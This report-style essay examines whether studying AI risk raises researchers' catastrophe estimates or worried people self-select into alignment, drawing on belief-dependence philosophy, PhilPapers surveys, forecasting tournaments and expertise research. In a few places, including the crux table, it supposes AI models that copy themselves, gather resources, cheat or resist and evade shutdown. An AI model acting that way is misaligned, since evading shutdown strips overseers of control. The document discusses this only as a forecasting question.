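Most real groups have both shared and private information, a situation that *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses. Fifty alignment researchers may have read the same essays but each run a different experiment. It makes sense to count the essays as evidence only once and ask each researcher what she has seen that the others haven't.

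### When followers add evidence

Philosophers have debated whether someone who got a belief from another person adds evidence for it, and Alvin Goldman answers using conditional probability. Suppose Dev accepts an argument about AI risk, and then Wanjiru does too. Her agreement is extra evidence only if she was more likely to follow Dev when the argument is sound than when it is unsound. If she would have believed whatever Dev believed, her agreement adds nothing, and the same is true of any number of people like her.

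David Coady objected that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If Wanjiru compared several people and chose Dev because he has good judgement, her agreement is some evidence that he is reliable. Jennifer Lackey went further and argued that agreement among people who rely on the same source can still have value, because they can still think for themselves. They may check the source against what they already know, look out for signs of error and be able to answer objections.

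*Belief dependence* (2019) offers a way to combine these points, by asking whether anyone should have expected the agreement in advance. If it was certain that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. If some of them might well have dissented, their agreement is worth more. On this test, agreement among new staff at an organisation that hires only worried people is worth very little. Agreement between Dev, who began as a sceptic, and an economist who had never heard of alignment would be worth much more. (In fact Dev thinks the arguments are wrong, so the economist would have to manage without him.)

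Shared arguments can also be sound. Number theorists all believe there are infinitely many primes, and many of them learned it from the same short proof. The proof is a good reason to believe the theorem, regardless of how many people accept it or whether they discovered it independently.

But anyone can check that proof in an afternoon, and a mathematician who found a gap in it would become famous. Arguments for AI catastrophe have steps that require judgement, such as whether training would produce goals nobody intended and whether people would notice in time. Two competent readers can therefore accept the same step and both be wrong for the same reason.

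### What a bare correlation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious and a 90% chance that it is slight. She then learns that alignment researchers give higher estimates of catastrophe than their colleagues. She would have expected this with 95% probability if the danger is serious, and still with 80% probability if it is slight, because worried people go into alignment and read the same things. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so her 10% rises only to 11.7%.

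The opposite finding would have changed her estimate much more, because a result that goes against the expected selection is more informative than one that fits it. By the same figures, alignment researchers had a 5% chance of turning out no more worried than their colleagues if the danger is serious, and a 20% chance if it is slight. The ratio would have been 0.25, lowering her estimate from 10% to 2.7%.

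A reader who had never thought of selection would react more strongly to the gap. If she thought the gap had only a 30% chance of appearing when the danger is slight, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2 and her estimate would rise from 10% to 26%. Much of the disagreement about how far to trust alignment researchers may therefore come from different assumptions about how much selection there is.

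The same method can compare the accounts. A reader might start by giving learning, selection and shared exposure a one-in-three chance each of being the main cause of the gap. All three predict the gap equally well, so finding it doesn't change those chances. She then learns that students assigned to a course on AI risk raised their estimates. If this result had a 70% chance under either learning or shared exposure and a 10% chance under selection, learning and shared exposure would rise to 47% each, and selection would fall to 7%.

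Next, she learns that engaged researchers have forecast AI progress better than their colleagues. If that result had a 60% chance if learning explains the gap and a 20% chance under either of the other explanations, the probability of learning rises to 72%, while shared exposure falls to 24% and selection to 3%. These inputs are invented, and real results may well point the other way. The calculation also assumes one main cause, which is a simplification. But it shows why two modest tests that distinguish between the explanations are more informative than a dozen surveys that find the same gap again.

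### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a useful comparison because they specialize in a question that nobody can settle by observation, whether God exists, and they answer it very differently from other philosophers. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers, according to figures that De Cruz compiled. Only 47 of the 931 respondents were philosophers of religion, but later surveys found much the same. De Cruz reports in *Religious disagreement* that 60.5% of 119 philosophers of religion were theists in 2014, compared with 15% of other philosophers.

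This led to an argument about deference much like the one about AI risk. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the 2020 PhilPapers survey, argues that if any philosophers are experts on God, it is philosophers of religion, not philosophers in general, two-thirds of whom lean towards atheism. When De Cruz published an earlier survey, the main reply to this kind of argument was that believers choose the field and then judge its arguments with bias (exapologist 2012, *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*).

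There is some evidence about what philosophers believed before they specialised, unlike for AI researchers. In the 2014 survey, only 17.6% of all respondents reported a significant change in religious outlook since graduate school, and De Cruz concludes that self-selection probably explains why theism is more common among philosophers of religion. The figure for theists was 24.2%, including those who only moved from one form of belief to another. Even if a quarter of the theists in philosophy of religion had acquired their belief since graduate school, the rest would make up about 46% of the field, three times the share of theists among other philosophers.

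De Cruz later asked 139 philosophers of religion how their beliefs had changed over their lives. Seventeen had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, points out that these counts are misleading because most of the respondents were theists. The figures imply that about 91 started as believers and 34 as atheists or agnostics, so roughly 19% of the believers lost their belief and 38% of the non-believers gained one.

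Rasmussen's correction helps show which way the arguments push people, but it does little to explain the gap in belief between philosophers of religion and their colleagues. Conversions in the two directions nearly cancel out, with a net loss of four believers. Most theists in the field were already theists when they entered it, and 43.9% of respondents said that a religious upbringing or identity was among their reasons for specialising. The survey could not reach people who lost their faith and then left the field, or non-believers who found the field's arguments weak and chose another subject.

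Training may still have some effect. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes De Cruz as saying that she first saw mainly confirmation bias in how philosophers rated arguments about God, but a finer analysis showed that specialising in the field also made a difference. People can change their opinion of particular arguments without changing their conclusion, and this seems common among philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compared answers from people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, and most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so people who moved in opposite directions would cancel out.

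The comparison shows that selection can produce gaps far larger than any between alignment researchers and other AI researchers, but not that it did so in AI. Religious belief usually starts in childhood, long before people choose a specialty, whereas few alignment researchers grew up expecting AI to kill them. Many first encountered the arguments within a few years of choosing the career, so it is harder to separate the belief that led them to the field from what they learned along the way.

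Selection also doesn't show whether the people selected are right. De Cruz argues that when a Christian philosopher realises that his upbringing led him into the field, this doesn't give him a reason to think his views are unreliable. She is more troubled by the many religious views that the field hardly examines because so few of its members hold them. Similarly, the essay that frightened Wanjiru at nineteen explains why she is in alignment, but her arguments may still be good. But an outsider shouldn't treat the number of worried people in alignment as the number whom the evidence persuaded.

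### Feedback and a learnable environment

Even if learning caused the whole gap, the engaged group's estimates would deserve extra trust only if people can learn to predict catastrophe. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, lists five components of competence, and domain knowledge is only one of them. As his subtitle indicates, he gives special weight to the characteristics of the task.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition requires stable links between cues and outcomes, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did. Confidence cannot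 replace these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure even after results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Shanteau's review, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found expertise in groups including astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule.

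Alignment researchers are probably better at judging their own methods than at predicting extinction. A researcher who tries a new way to stop a model from cheating may know by the evening whether it worked, and after a few hundred attempts her hunches about such methods should be somewhat reliable. Nobody has had any such practice at predicting human extinction. The feedback is also lopsided, since each year without a catastrophe seems to support the optimists slightly, but if the pessimists are right, there may be no survivors to confirm it.

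Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires predicting how companies and governments will behave over decades. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. This difficulty applies to superforecasters as well as AI specialists, so it is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates.

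Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reason carefully about events they have never seen. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100 because their theory has correctly predicted many earlier ones. Arguments about AI catastrophe don't rest on a theory with a comparable record, though researchers can test some of their steps on present systems, such as whether models resist shutdown.

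Reputation can't make up for missing evidence of expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, and caution against relying on credentials or on how expert someone's reasoning looks. By that standard, Wanjiru could show expertise by predicting in writing which safety methods will fail on the next generation of models, and being more accurate than Ruth and a few superforecasters.

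## Do people change their estimates after engaging with the arguments?

People with settled views on AI risk barely change their estimates, even after weeks of arguing with the other side. Researchers without settled views may change theirs more. "Technical engagement" here means time spent on the risks and the arguments about them. Comparing the same people's estimates before and after they engage is the most direct way to check whether people who already have higher estimates are more likely to engage.

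### Months of argument in the XPT

The XPT organisers paid people to persuade one another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge on good answers. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the whole tournament, across all the hazards it covered.

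Readers and participants suggested that the tournament's discussions had been too shallow. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never seriously encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, was unprepared for smart people who thought recent advances were mostly hype, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. Another participant, Damien Laird, recalled that people posted fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on.

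### A longer and closer exchange

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a follow-up partly to test these objections. It brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

The sceptics came from the XPT. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put that chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of these people had good forecasting records.

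This recruitment left out everyone in the middle, including researchers with a vague estimate of 5% and no firm opinion, who are probably the easiest people to persuade.

Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This definition of catastrophe is narrower than the one used in this report, because it leaves out a future in which billions of people live on under AI systems they can't control.

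The organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

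| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The group's median rose slightly while its mean fell, so the sceptics as a group did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

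The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but much of that was a reaction to the news. Three concerned participants said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were starting to respond to the risk. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 points. The whole group of 11 fell by about 51 points in total (4.6 on average), so these three account for about three-quarters of the drop.

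Of the other three who lowered their estimates, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it. The third gave no reason. The arguments themselves probably contributed little more than one percentage point per person.

The sceptics moved very little in terms of odds. Going from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplied their odds of catastrophe by 1.2, whereas reaching the concerned group's original 25% would have required a factor of about 333. A typical AI researcher who started at 5% and moved by the same factor as the sceptics would end at 5.9%. That increase would account for about a quarter of the four-point gap in the 2023 AI Impacts survey between researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and those who had thought little. But typical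 researchers are probably easier to move than people recruited for their scepticism, so engagement could well have a larger effect on them.

The sceptics' reaction bears on whether studying AI risk makes people worried or worried people are more likely to study it. The sceptics were almost assigned to study the risks, since the organisers gave them a reading list, presumably drawn mostly from the worried side, and paid them by the hour to think about it. If exposure to the arguments were enough to cause worry, 80 hours should have had a visible effect.

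### How well the two sides understood each other

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Sceptics wrote that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group described the sceptics' position in much the same terms. The sceptics could also describe the concerned group's arguments that nobody knows how to align advanced AI and that commercial pressure discourages caution.

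Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. They call their evidence moderate in one part of the report and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because they compared the summaries themselves, and people can list an argument without understanding why others find it persuasive. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them.

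A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed a significant omission in the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position. The summary left out the group's first argument, that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

Estimates of catastrophe can differ by almost any amount depending on whether people think catastrophe or survival requires a long chain of events. Suppose catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance. Its probability is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Suppose instead that survival requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The probability of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about 67% for catastrophe. Two people could agree about most of the individual steps and still reach estimates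 this far apart if they disagree about which outcome is the default.

### What each side said would change its mind

The participants also searched for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates, nearly all of which they could check by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. The table gives the two groups' median answers for six events. Without news of any of these events, the concerned group's median estimate was about 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%.

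| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Estimate if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Estimate if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
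| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

Each group would revise its estimates most if people like its own members changed their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall by about three-quarters and the sceptics' wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it also means that neither side trusts the other's experts to recognise such evidence reliably.

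Only the question about self-copying models seemed likely to narrow the gap between the groups. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report all three abilities "in the wild". The concerned group's median stays at 25% because its members disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving early, others that testers were catching problems in time. One participant would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a model that openly demonstrated such abilities would probably be aligned.

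Even this question explains little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. Yael would go to 30.5% if testers report the abilities and to 19.4% if they don't. Blake would stay near 0.2% either way. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, and averaging their odds (with a geometric mean) gives about 22%. The expected gap once the answer is known is then

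0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = about 21.7 percentage points,

compared with 22.7 now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points instead of 1.0, apparently because they take the percentage from a logarithmic measure, but on either figure the question closes only about 5% of the gap.

The small reduction is unsurprising, because a consistent person can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. If Yael expected to be less worried in 2030, she should be less worried already. Using the 31.5% probability she gives the finding, her possible future estimates average exactly 22.9%, her current estimate, and the expected gap doesn't shrink. It shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does. For the same reason, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

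Several cruxes together might explain much more, but participants didn't estimate combinations. Their answers were also unstable. They spent ten minutes, and later an hour, considering a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37% the first time and 17% the second. With more thought, the scenario went from raising their estimate to slightly lowering it, possibly because people who survive such warnings have a chance to respond.

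People also seem to be bad at predicting what will change their estimates. The median concerned participant said that a US law requiring AI systems to be tested before release would make no difference to their estimate. But policy news, some of it much vaguer than a law, was the most common reason that group gave for lowering an estimate during the project.

### Interviews with ordinary AI researchers

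The XPT and the follow-up mostly involved people who already had a position. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed a more typical group. According to *Interviews*, a website about the project, 92 of the 97 interviewees were randomly selected from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid Zoom conversations of 40 to 60 minutes.

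The interviews covered the alignment problem and instrumental convergence. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers who reported back said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high share for a conversation of less than an hour, especially since Field's short reading passages had no statistically significant effect.

"A lasting effect" could mean that someone raised their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 10%, but it could also mean that they started reading about alignment, remembered a term they hadn't known, or became convinced that the worriers were wrong. There was no comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else, and people may exaggerate how much a conversation affected them when the person who led it asks.

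The sample may have made this worse. Few people replied to the invitation emails, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly people, who may be more eager than most to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered. Gates says the emails did not mention AI safety, so existing worry about AI should have had less effect on who replied.

It is unclear whether seniority or prior familiarity makes researchers harder to persuade. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for demographic characteristics that predicted a lasting effect, but called the process messy and gave up on releasing an analysis that showed each step, so others can't check any pattern Gates found.

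Courses and fellowships in AI safety work with people at a similar stage for much longer, but they attract students who already take the subject seriously. A poll of those who finish would also miss anyone who found the arguments weak and left. An oversubscribed course could avoid both problems by admitting applicants by lottery, then asking all applicants for an estimate a year later, including those who dropped out or were not admitted.

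### Hinton, Bengio and less famous changes of mind

The best-known changes of mind are Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's in 2023. When Hinton left Google that May, he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. Bengio said ChatGPT had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He had known about the safety arguments for years without taking them to heart.

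Both men had decades of technical experience before they became publicly alarmed, so experience alone had not made them worried. By their own accounts, they changed their minds mostly because of how well new systems performed. They seem to have been learning from evidence more than joining a community that shares a set of essays, although people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often such changes happen, because researchers who become more worried get more publicity than those who become less worried. Suppose 50 prominent researchers become much more worried and another 50 become much less worried. If the news covers one in five of the first group but only one in fifty of the second, the public hears about ten researchers who became more worried and one who became less worried.

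Some people do lower their estimates. The participant in the 2023 project who went from 60% to 30% did so in two months, and is identified only by an alias. Many of the specialists in Clarke and colleagues' survey had also lowered their estimates, at least for the "Superintelligence" scenario.

### Already informed, or resistant to evidence?

Small shifts could mean that people had already taken the arguments into account. The sceptics in the 2023 project had argued about AI in the XPT the year before, and the concerned participants worked on the subject. On this reading, people mostly change their views when they first meet the arguments, before anyone asks them for a number. Gates's interviews fit this, since many of the interviewees had presumably given the risks little thought.

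The other reading is that people's broader outlooks determine how they respond to almost any argument, and Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this too. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics doubted that AI would end humanity this century, but the two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery in that time.

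*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with identical priors, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities, must end up with the same probability. The participants knew each other's numbers and still differed by a factor of more than 100, so they must have started with different priors, doubted each other's reasoning or fallen short of perfect rationality. Their answers about whose change of mind would matter suggest that much of the disagreement came from doubting each other's reasoning.

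One commenter on the institute's summary wrote that if a long argument can't bring intelligent people with excellent forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, the argument is probably not good enough. The commenter added that people in AI safety have more at stake, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

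This is a fair challenge, but the organisers chose these forecasters because the argument had failed to convince them, so their continued doubt is much weaker evidence than the same result from a random group of superforecasters would be. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can cite the historical record. People may therefore prefer theory because of the position they are defending, not because of their general outlook.

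Experts who work with their opponents also often change their views only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had done joint research with people they disagreed with, roughly 34% of participants said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for the question of extinction by 2100.

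Several members of the concerned group changed their estimates within weeks when governments began to react, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they resist all evidence. They seem to have responded more readily to events than to arguments. The sceptics said they would too, and that a report of models copying themselves and evading shutdown would raise their median estimate tenfold. They thought such a report had only a 1% chance of appearing by 2030, so their small shifts in 2023 could mean either that they resist evidence or that they had not yet seen the kind of event that would change their minds.

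## Have people with higher estimates forecast AI progress better?

AI experts give higher catastrophe estimates than superforecasters, and they have also been less wrong about how fast AI would improve. But among individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. "Technical engagement" here mostly means research specialty, because the best data come from comparing AI experts with superforecasters.

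### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score estimates of extinction by 2100 in time to find out who forecasts well, and even survival would be only weak evidence. It would favour an extinction estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by a factor of only 1.03, because those estimates imply survival chances of 99.62% and 97%. Researchers therefore score forecasts about AI progress that resolve within a few years, hoping that people who do well on these are also more reliable about catastrophe.

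A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. XPT participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores are

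(1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955.

Anyone who had shrugged and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she reports 2%, it is 0.2 × 0.98² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.19, which is worse. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

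Forecasting scores can only rank people who answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise.

### The XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The experts are participants with relevant expertise, presumably the AI specialists.

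| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did. All four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they aren't independent tests. Anyone who guessed that rate correctly would have done well on every row.

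Google's and OpenAI's models also only just reached gold at the IMO, by solving the same five of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked prudent for at least another year.

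An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. Knowing the field seems to have helped people correct their forecasts, but it wasn't essential, since the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated, along with Steinhardt.

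Experts did less well at forecasting the inputs to AI systems. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts of yearly growth in training spending. Superforecasters predicted 6.4% to 11% and a mixed group of experts predicted 5.7% to 19.5%, while the research organisation Epoch AI put it at 34% to 91.4%. Both groups' forecasts were far below Epoch's figure, which is itself an estimate.

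Across all 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate XPT groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that did not beat extending the trend, so a good score is weak evidence of deep understanding.

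The climate forecasts are another reason for caution. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. So experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth only where progress turned out to be fast. The AI and climate experts were presumably different people, so this doesn't show that any one person is biased, but it fits the idea that specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

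### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-range forecasts with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak relationship could still have gone unnoticed. With at most 169 participants, a measured correlation below about 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. Luck in the accuracy scores also makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one. If luck accounts for half the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14.

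The accuracy measure also seems to cover all the subjects together, including unrelated ones such as hydrogen, so the result is better evidence about general forecasting skill than about skill at forecasting AI. A better test would use only the AI questions and compare people within each group. Experts as a group had both higher catastrophe estimates and better AI forecasts, so pooling the groups could produce a correlation even if the more accurate AI experts were no more worried than the less accurate ones.

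### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most of them had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, whereas only 38% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%.

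| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
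| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive, and much better than the XPT's. But the respondents were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and some of them probably answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. More seriously, no group of unworried people answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse. The closest comparison is between respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with those who expected it later slightly ahead.

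The group did no better than chance on three questions more closely related to danger. OpenAI grades its models' risks, and respondents estimated the probability that each grade would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. All three grades rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have given. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons. This worried group underestimated one of the developments that would seem to justify its worry, though three questions are very few.

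### Superforecasters catch up

By spring 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts, at least on one important measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR tracks this figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, for the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

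On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result covered about 85% of the rise the experts had expected by December. It doesn't yet prove their forecast wrong on its own, but a model that handles tasks 10% longer would pass it. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, another of the Institute's accounts of its panel's 2026 forecasts, says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

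Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a scale that goes up to 10, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. The experts' lead in the XPT may therefore have come from noticing the speed of AI progress earlier, a useful but temporary advantage.

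### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys contain older predictions from ordinary researchers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected forecasts for 39 tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model, with about 250 estimates per task. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

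That definition makes the forecasts hard to score. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab has tried it. Scoring in 2026 also counts tasks achieved earlier than forecast but not those that will be achieved later than forecast, which makes researchers look more cautious than they were.

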